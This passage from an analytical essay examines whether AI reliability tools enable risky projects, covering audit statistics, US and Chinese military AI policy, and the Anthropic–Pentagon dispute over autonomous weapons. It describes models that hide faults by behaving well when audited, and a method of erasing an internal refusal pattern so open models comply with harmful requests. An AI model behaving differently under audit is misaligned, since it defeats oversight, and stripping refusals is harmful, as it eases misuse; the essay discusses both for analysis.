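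In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, saying that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company also argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

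Anthropic kept its existing protections. Stronger ones it had required of itself, such as security against theft by governments, became recommendations for the whole industry. It promised regular public reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first because it made the release of a dangerously unsafe model more likely, but came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also pointed out that the old rule was flawed because a company that has to pause when it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it.

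Anthropic's weaker promise to stop also affects whether safety tools enable dangerous projects. Fewer projects now depend on its safety research for their release, because Anthropic is more likely to release them without adequate safeguards.

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down without a rule requiring it to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers needed to go more slowly, though he still considered a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 technical employees to projects that included alignment. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing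 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic's website shows that the July version of the policy was still in force on 2 December.

This looks like a marginal project in progress. Anthropic has the skill, the money and the wish to train the model, and Amodei said he might extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). If they do improve enough, that improvement will have allowed the project to go ahead. But six weeks is a short wait, and Amodei himself will judge whether the progress is sufficient. A year's delay while competitors overtook the company would be much stronger evidence that fear of error was holding the project back.

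### Real assurance and false confidence

A clean result is worth only as much as the tool's ability to catch the fault in question. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden tendency that will cause an accident, and an audit catches such tendencies 75% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the tendency is there falls to

(0.10 × 0.25) ÷ (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) ≈ 2.7%.

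If the tendency also leads the model to behave well during audits, the audit might catch it only 10% of the time. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the tendency is then about 9.1%, hardly lower than before. If an accident would cause a loss of 100, the developer believes the expected loss is 2.7 when it is 9.1. The developer therefore goes ahead with a project worth 5 that it would have refused had it known the true figure.

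Developers can measure how much an audit misses by planting faults in models and counting how many the auditors find, as in the March 2025 exercise. By the 3/n rule, auditors would have to find 60 out of 60 planted faults to show that an audit misses fewer than 5%. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of faults that someone thought to plant. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to test its auditing methods adversarially, which is more useful for measuring what audits miss than another audit that finds no faults.

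Like the barriers in gene-splicing laboratories, reliability tools work best together if they fail for different reasons. When a model recognises a test, its internal activity may still show that it has done so, and a network barrier works whether or not the model is honest. A second set of behavioural tests adds little if the model can recognise it by the same signs as the first.

### Who gets the tools

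Amodei argues that publishing safety research lets other companies adopt it, which makes their models safer too. Publication also lets outside researchers check the methods. Amodei urged academics and competitors to work on interpretability, and Anthropic released tools for tracing features in open-weight models in May 2025.

One argument against publishing interpretability research is that it can speed up AI development. Interpretability researchers described a mechanism that language models use to copy patterns from earlier in a text, and engineers later used tasks based on it when designing a faster kind of model. In a 2023 essay, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan weighed such risks and favoured publishing most interpretability work, with more care over results likely to speed up AI development. Publishing a detailed account of an audit may also teach the next model what an audit looks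 like, because developers train new models on text from the internet.

People can also use interpretability to remove safeguards. In 2024 researchers studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that a single pattern of internal activity largely determined whether each one refused a request. When they erased the pattern, the models complied with harmful requests and kept nearly all their other abilities. Hobbyists soon used the method to produce uncensored versions of popular models. For them it was a reliability tool, since it stopped the models from failing to do what they asked. But a refusal is closer to a failure to act than to an accident, so preventing refusals made misuse easier without relieving any fear of error.

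Leaving hazardous data out of training makes a safeguard that is harder to remove. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models, though further training might undo it. AISI also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological tools from published papers. To the extent that they can, controlling the tools protects less than it seems to, and the important decision is whether to publish the paper.

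Small groups probably gain little from better assurance, at least if they resemble Aum Shinrikyo, which accidents did not deter. A cautious government or company is more likely to benefit. If it downloads an open-weight model, it can look for hidden faults without the developer's permission, using the same published methods whether it plans to put the model in a hospital, a power grid or a surveillance system.

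But most open-weight developers do not publish their training data, which the three successful teams in Anthropic's exercise had along with the weights. An outside auditor may therefore miss a fault that the developer could have found. If the audit finds no fault, a government that overlooks this limitation could deploy the model with more confidence than the evidence supports.

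## Reliability rules for military AI in the United States and China

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a panel set up by Congress and led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In March 2021 it warned that if military AI systems routinely failed to work as designed, or behaved unpredictably in ways that did serious harm, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them, Congress would not fund them and the public would not support them.

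The commission wanted the armed forces to have these systems. It opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, and it urged the government to invest in testing so that users could have "justified confidence" in AI. Its warning was therefore a prediction about marginal projects, made by people who wanted those projects to go ahead. The record since then gives some idea of whether leaders, operators and Congress have held back.

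### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The revised version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further operator action, even if the operator could still override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has picked. These may include a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

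Both kinds must first go through realistic testing, including against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. This is the right demand, because an opponent who chooses the inputs can greatly raise a model's failure rate. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable failure rate, as Carl Walske's limits for nuclear weapons did when they allowed a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion in an accident. It requires developers of autonomous weapons to provide "sufficient confidence" that failures are rare and limited, and leaves the Pentagon's research chief to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

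The weapon must also finish its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for instructions. This limits the damage from a fault that testing missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone picks a wrong target once in every thousand hours of searching. The chance of a wrongful attack is 0.2% if the drone has to stop after two hours, and about 9.5% if it may search for a hundred. But the limit applies to each drone separately, so a commander who sends out five hundred drones for two hours each should still expect one wrongful attack.

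After the first operational tests, developers must test any further change to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. They must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. These requirements are in tension because even a thousand clean trials of the old software are only indirect evidence about the new software.

Finally, some weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the purchasing chief for the second. They check the design and testing plans at the first review and the test results at the second. Lawyers also review the weapon at both stages.

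| Example | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a target a person chose | No |
| A supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a ship with a crew | No |
| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vehicle by firing at equipment | No |
| A device that stalls vehicles' engines without using lethal force | No |
| A drone that searches an area and attacks the tanks it finds | Yes, twice |
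| The same drone, substantially changed to attack other kinds of target | Yes, twice more |

The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, or software that is not part of a weapon, even if that software recommends targets.

The directive also requires developers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. The definition expressly rules out achieving safety by never attacking anything. The directive sets rules for building autonomous weapons and does not forbid any category of weapon.

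In 2019 a spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The review had therefore rejected nothing by then, though it may have discouraged people from proposing weapons that would need it. Officials have since declined to say whether any weapon has needed it.

Accidents have not ended the use of the exempt weapons either. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which can operate in an automatic mode, shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. The Army kept the Patriot in service because it had no other good defence against ballistic missiles.

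### Two readings of the 2023 revision

The revision appeared to tighten the rules by adding the limit on area, a set of ethical principles for AI, and a requirement for a new review when a weapon's software or mission changes substantially. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the limit on area but thought the revision had weakened other rules. The old directive was supposed to "ensure" that weapons were robust, while the new one repeatedly requires only "sufficient confidence". This criticism is partly fair, but the stated purpose of the new directive's section on testing is still to ensure that weapons work as expected.

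Others read the revision as a route to approval. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association said it was meant to "give a green light to commanders and project managers", because they would now know what criteria they had to satisfy. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) quotes several specialists who broadly agreed with him. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies autonomous weapons, said the old directive had demanded a review without explaining how to get one. The new version has a flow chart, and a working group to advise on the process. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, pointed to the new exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. A robot carrying supplies through enemy territory could now have an autonomous gun without senior approval, provided the gun fired only at equipment.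 (Enemy tanks usually have people in them, as the article points out.)

A third view is that the revision changed little. Lawfare, a national security law website, published an analysis calling it "substantively not that different from the original". Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, called the changes relatively minor when he presented them.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives a better reason to believe Klare. He writes that before the revision, many people in the Pentagon thought the directive banned autonomous weapons. Some still believed this two years after the revision, and he argues that such myths were holding weapons back through "fear of bureaucratic constraints, rather than the state of the technology".

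If he is right, much of what looked like fear of error was fear of being turned down. A clear approval procedure can relieve that fear without making any weapon safer. The two fears are related, because the Pentagon wrote the procedure to prevent accidents, but a better test would not help a manager who is waiting to learn how to get approval.

Clearer rules did not produce a rush of autonomous weapons. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years to counter China's larger forces. It had fielded hundreds by the deadline. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some of the systems had proved unreliable and that others were too expensive or too slow to build. Unreliability was therefore an obstacle, but a drone's failure to fly is not a dangerous error.

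### Speed over alignment

In a strategy dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, judged the risks of moving too slowly to be greater than those of "imperfect alignment". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, who issued the strategy, ordered seven fast-moving projects. One would develop AI agents to help run battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to destroying it). He also wanted the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

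The strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", which could mean either that testing delays new systems or that red tape delays testing. In a speech reported by Air University, the Air Force's college, Hegseth said that barriers in these areas now counted as "operational risks", which does not settle the meaning. Other evidence favours the first reading. The strategy set up a monthly board that can waive any non-statutory requirement, and the administration's budget request for the following year would have cut the Pentagon's independent testing office by two-thirds.

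The 30-day target would be hard to meet under the directive's retesting rule if a weapon contained a commercial model. Each replacement of the model would change the weapon's software, so testers would have to repeat at least part of their work within a month or miss the target. Most uses of commercial models are in offices and planning staffs, where the directive does not apply.

The strategy is the best evidence so far that fear of error, in the form of rules, had been slowing military AI. Officials set up a board to remove obstacles, which they would not normally do unless the obstacles were slowing work. But they accepted more risk because they believed they were in a race, not because a tool had reassured them. In the builder's rule, B had gone up while p had stayed the same.

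### The presidential memorandum and the missing revision

Five months later, the president made reliability an aim again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, calls for faster adoption and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers call alignment. Agencies must prioritise research on all four qualities. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and officials also had to plan a test range.

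Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he describes the approach as using the technology while building the means to trust it. The 2021 commission had recommended much the same. The memorandum's "assurance" also requires that no company be able to switch off or alter a system without the government's approval. This requirement is a response to Anthropic's refusal to supply fully autonomous weapons and is unrelated to accidents.

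The memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, which he must then review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has relaxed the reviews, tightened them or left them unchanged. A classified annex to the memorandum, also due on 3 September, may contain some of the new rules.

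Specialists have meanwhile argued over what the update should cover. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wanted clearer definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating target-selection software as a separate weapon system. This would close a large gap, since the present directive requires two senior reviews for a drone that finds tanks to attack on its own but may require none for a program that gives a pilot a list of buildings to bomb.

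### Objections in Congress

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in host countries. A host government might then close its bases or airspace to the United States. He added that an enemy who understood this might trick a badly tested weapon into causing such an incident. His argument implies a higher L in the builder's rule, because the Pentagon would lose bases as well as lives, and a higher p, because an enemy would have more reason to look for faults.

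He also told the news site NOTUS that if AI takes humans out of the decision to kill, "it becomes easier to kill people", and so easier to go to war. Better testing would answer the objection in his letter but not this one, because a weapon that never hit the wrong target would make war easier still.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a human operator in the loop. Horowitz says his office left that requirement out on purpose. A commander can comply by authorising a mission in which the weapon then finds its own targets. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defence Department official replied that the directive "maintains" that a human operator has always been in the loop.

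The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own rules on 10 June, as part of the annual defence bill. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the bill would write the review process into law, so that a board that can waive non-statutory requirements could no longer waive it. Autonomous weapons would need a way for people to intervene and a record of how they chose their targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Over time this could provide a measured accident rate, which neither AI companies nor gain-of-function laboratories have managed to produce. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the senators evidently did not see their safeguards as a way of stopping it. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon's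 discretion.

### Whether armed forces want weapons that work

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary who approved the 2023 directive, similarly said that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", according to Joint Base San Antonio.

This argument is persuasive for failures that hurt the force itself. Any commander would consider a drone that attacks its own side or wastes its missiles on decoys a bad weapon. The argument is less persuasive for harm to foreigners, which hurts the builder less than the victims. Early in the war with Iran in 2026, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military facility, and the war continued. According to NOTUS, the data were reportedly out of date. Whatever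 part AI played in choosing that target, even a perfectly reliable model would repeat the mistake if it used the same list.

Horowitz also thinks the reviews help to get weapons used, because operators may hesitate to rely on an autonomous weapon and a proper review can give them the confidence to do so. The Pentagon built its wider policy on the same idea. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, the department's "Responsible AI" programme was supposed to "overcome uncertainty and hesitancy" and so speed up adoption. The Pentagon therefore set up a reliability programme partly to allow projects that doubts about reliability would have held back.

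The Pentagon has since neglected the programme. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the responsible office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. GAO found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Yet the department counted 378 uses of AI that month, and in September Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare. Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for establishing the command, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If hesitancy were still the main obstacle to adopting AI, neglecting the office meant to overcome it should have slowed adoption, but there is little sign that it has.

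### Ten projects

GAO also surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, including tools for recognising targets and processing surveillance. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports the results. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six Responsible AI tenets, which cover areas such as oversight and testing. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment, although the tenets encourage such monitoring.

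Ten projects are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department. GAO did not choose them at random, and even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 7% to 65%. Some projects were at an early stage, and their teams may not have planned monitoring yet. The tenets are guidance rather than binding rules, and most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow them.

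The survey shows that such gaps exist in projects that GAO was able to examine. The count of six projects with identified risks is the easiest figure to misread, because those teams have at least looked for risks, while the other four projects may be safer or may have had less scrutiny. "Don't know" is the more worrying answer, because test results become outdated as software and enemies change, and teams need monitoring to notice when that happens.

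The survey is weaker evidence about whether fear of error holds projects back. The teams that knew of risks were carrying on, which suggests that the risks did not frighten them much. But GAO could survey only existing projects, so its ten would not include any idea an officer had dropped because the AI seemed too unpredictable.

### Chinese doubts

Chinese military writers have expressed worries much like those of the American commission. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The writers thought that China's armed forces lacked good data, partly because they have not fought a major war since 1979, and that their sensors and communications networks were inadequate. Many also doubted that commanders could trust AI, because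 nobody could fully explain its decisions, an enemy might deceive it, and a mistake in a crisis might escalate the conflict.

Only the second group of worries reflects fear of error. Poor data and weak networks limit what a military is able to do, and even a perfect method for explaining a model's decisions would not fix them. Such a method might well persuade a commander who had a working system but was afraid to use it.

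Journal articles may not reflect what commanders think. Researchers who want funding for trustworthy AI have a reason to stress how untrustworthy AI is, and the people buying weapons may not read the articles. Still, these researchers were writing in Chinese, for colleagues, about their own side's weaknesses, so the articles are unlikely to be propaganda for foreigners.

Newer evidence shows that these doubts have not stopped the Chinese military from buying AI. In 2025, Bresnick and CSET colleagues Cole McFaul and Daniel Chou published a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. That October, Reuters used patents and procurement records to report that Chinese forces and their suppliers were working on robot dogs that scout in packs and drone swarms that track targets. The state arms maker Norinco had already shown a military vehicle that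 used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and could drive itself on support missions. The army had also paraded new uncrewed aircraft and ground robots through Beijing in September.

None of this shows how much autonomy the machines are given. A contract can end in a failed prototype, and a drone on a parade truck might need a pilot for every shot. The doubts could therefore be delaying the most important step, letting the weapon choose its target, while purchases go ahead. China's official policy would permit that step. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" ones, and defined them so narrowly that the ban would not cover a weapon people could stop after launch.

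The American memorandum of June 2026 claims that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The journal articles suggest that, at least among researchers, China is more hesitant than that. If Chinese commanders share those doubts, American officials are accepting extra risk partly to stay ahead of weapons that China is slower to trust than they assume. Their position would resemble that of the builders of the first atomic bomb, who hurried to beat a German bomb that was never close to completion.

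## Anthropic's refusal to supply fully autonomous weapons

Anthropic was less willing than the Pentagon to accept the risk of errors. In February 2026 it refused to let its models control fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding, citing unreliability as one reason. The Pentagon then set out to remove the company from its supply chain.

According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". That autumn, officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead,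 and the strategy of January 2026 made similar wording compulsory in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's head, Amodei, that the company's concerns were "understandable" and gave him three days to drop them. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

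### What Amodei refused, and why

Amodei (2026) gave the company's public answer two days later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He did not reject fully autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". But he said the best current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that Anthropic would not knowingly put American troops and civilians at risk. By his account, the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

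Amodei had said much the same in a January email to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. He explained that the proposed limits came from what Anthropic knew of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Since he gave this reason in private as well as in public, the objection was probably sincere.

Amodei's second reason for refusing, in the same statement, was that without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained soldiers, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". Better models would not provide all of those guardrails. A drone that never mistook a truck for a tank might still carry out an unlawful order that a soldier would have refused, and someone would still have to decide who may launch it, who can call it back and who is responsible for its mistakes.

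Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance mostly on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He called this "incompatible with democratic values". A more accurate model would make the problem worse by producing a better picture. The emails did raise one worry about error, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the main objection was to surveillance that worked, even if it was still legal, so Anthropic could not have agreed to "any lawful use" without dropping that objection.

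### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mostly argued about who should judge whether Claude was reliable enough. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, its position was that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. This is reasonable, because officials know the missions and answer to an elected president and to Congress, while Amodei is not elected. Officials also cannot call a supplier for permission during a battle. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had told officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

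The Pentagon also denied wanting what Anthropic had refused to supply. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to use AI to develop weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the Pentagon wanted the freedom to build such weapons without asking Anthropic, whose refusal was not delaying any particular one.

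The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might alter or limit the model. In a memo of 2 March, Michael described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that the company might disable in the middle of an operation. He was alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before it acted that the company had no objection to that use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the Pentagon in court, argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will work when needed.

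Both sides therefore thought Claude might fail in war. Anthropic feared that it would attack the wrong people, and the Pentagon feared that it would stop working. The Pentagon's fear resembles the fear that a weapon will be a dud, except that a model that stops halfway through an operation can get soldiers killed. This fear led the Pentagon to change suppliers rather than use less AI.

### The designations and the August ruling

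On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal decision, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

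One of the laws covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The other, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic challenged the designation under the first law in California and the designation under the second in Washington. In March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation while she heard the case. In April, the Washington court declined to suspend the second, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

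In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had no adequate basis for calling it a saboteur. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic.

The evidence in her case also weakens the claim that Claude was unusually unpredictable. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Unrebutted evidence from Anthropic showed that the company could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was a contractual promise that the company could not enforce by technical means.

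### The appeal court's decision

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. (In a 2025 incident, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix.) The dispute over the military operation had also left officials unsure whether Claude would perform as they needed.

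Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports much of the rest of the reasoning. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive. He answered the point about installed models by noting that the Pentagon would need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

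Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage, so she read that word as covering only deceptive and subversive conduct. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whoever replaced the company would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

Katsas was right that testing one version of a model is weak evidence about the next. But the argument applies to every developer that trains its models to refuse some requests, as the main American ones do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. If that had been the Pentagon's real worry, it should have hesitated over Anthropic's competitors too, since Anthropic differed from them mainly in having refused.

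On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

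### Other suppliers

At the February meeting, Hegseth said he had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater", though he was judging a competitor. The following week, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told employees that they did not get to weigh in on whether particular military operations were good or bad, according to a transcript quoted by Techdirt. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, a customer of both companies. The deal shows that the Pentagon could buy advanced AI elsewhere, but not that OpenAI's models will control fully autonomous weapons.

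The military also did not stop using Claude at once. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, it relied heavily on the model to select targets in Iran, through a system run by the contractor Palantir, and struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Officials said that humans made the final decisions. Anthropic's restriction would therefore still have allowed most military uses of its models, including some that helped to kill people.

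### Whether a better test would have changed the outcome

For Anthropic, supplying a model for such a weapon looks like a marginal project. The company had a willing customer, thought the weapons might be necessary and offered to work on improving reliability. Strong enough evidence that a model was reliable would have removed its first objection. But doubts about reliability had not deterred the customer, so a better test would have added one more supplier to those already available.

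One company's fear of error does little to stop a project when the customer can go to another supplier. Suppose five companies could supply a suitable model and each, independently, has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the customer finds a supplier about two times in three. Anthropic's work on reliability would enable the weapon only if the other companies also refused, or if their models were so much worse that the Pentagon would not use them.

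A customer can also overcome a supplier's fear by punishing refusal. If F is the penalty for refusing, a supplier that cares only about expected gains agrees when

B + F > p × L.

Suppose a contract is worth 10 to a supplier, but the expected loss from accidents is 30. The supplier does better to refuse. If refusing also brings a penalty of 25, the supplier does better to agree, although the weapon is as dangerous as before. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million, while the company told Lin's court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The penalty was thus perhaps ten times the value of the contract or more. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, criticizes the appeal ruling for leaving other contractors less certain of where they stand. A supplier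 with the same doubts but less money may well not voice them.

Anthropic refused despite the threat, which suggests that accidents were not its only concern. It told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". In a January essay, Amodei had also called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". This fear is about weapons that work, so better testing would not relieve it.

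| Objection | What would remove it | Effect of a more reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: current models are too unreliable to control weapons | A convincing test | Removes it |
| Anthropic: proper oversight and guardrails do not exist | New rules, procedures and controls | Removes little of it |
| Anthropic: mass domestic surveillance is undemocratic | No technical improvement | Makes it stronger |
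| The Pentagon: the supplier may alter or limit the model | Control over new versions, or a way to find hidden restrictions | Removes part of it |

An objection that no longer applies once a model passes a test gives researchers something definite to work on, and a general who rejects a company's moral views may still listen to its engineers. But anyone who relies on it has already agreed to the weapon on certain conditions, and the remaining dispute is over whether the test was hard enough. Someone who opposes fully autonomous weapons altogether gains only a delay from it. The objection to surveillance does not weaken as models improve, though it did not persuade the Pentagon either.

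Amodei did not say in his statement what failure rate he would accept or who would test for it. If Anthropic's researchers make a model reliable enough, the company will have to supply it for these weapons or explain why the lack of oversight is still a reason to refuse.

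## When added safety raises total risk: the formal arguments

The builder's rule covers only the decision to start a project. Builders also decide how fast to go and how much to attempt, and a reliability tool can affect those decisions even when the project would have gone ahead without it. If people respond to a safer machine by using it more dangerously, they may cancel some or all of the improvement, or even raise the risk above its original level.

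### Drivers and seat belts

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim of this kind in 1975. In the 1960s the US government began requiring seat belts and other protection in new cars, and engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths, largely because drivers took more risks. His figures over time suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were dying and drivers were having more non-fatal accidents.

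Many later studies found much less compensation, or none. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied state laws that made drivers wear seat belts. They found that belts saved lives, with no significant sign that people who wore them drove more carelessly. Studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, found more compensation. The difference makes sense because a racing driver can win by going slightly faster, while a commuter saves only a minute or two.

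James Hedlund, a specialist in road safety, reviewed the evidence in 2000 and named four conditions that make compensation more likely. People must know about the safety measure, it must affect them, they must have a reason to change their behaviour, and they must be free to change it. A steel beam inside a car door fails the first condition because most drivers don't know it is there. An AI developer probably meets all four. It knows the results of its own audits, an accident would hurt it, competition gives it a reason to hurry, and it decides what to release. Compensation is therefore plausible in AI, though Hedlund's conditions do not show how large it would be.

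### A builder who chooses the speed

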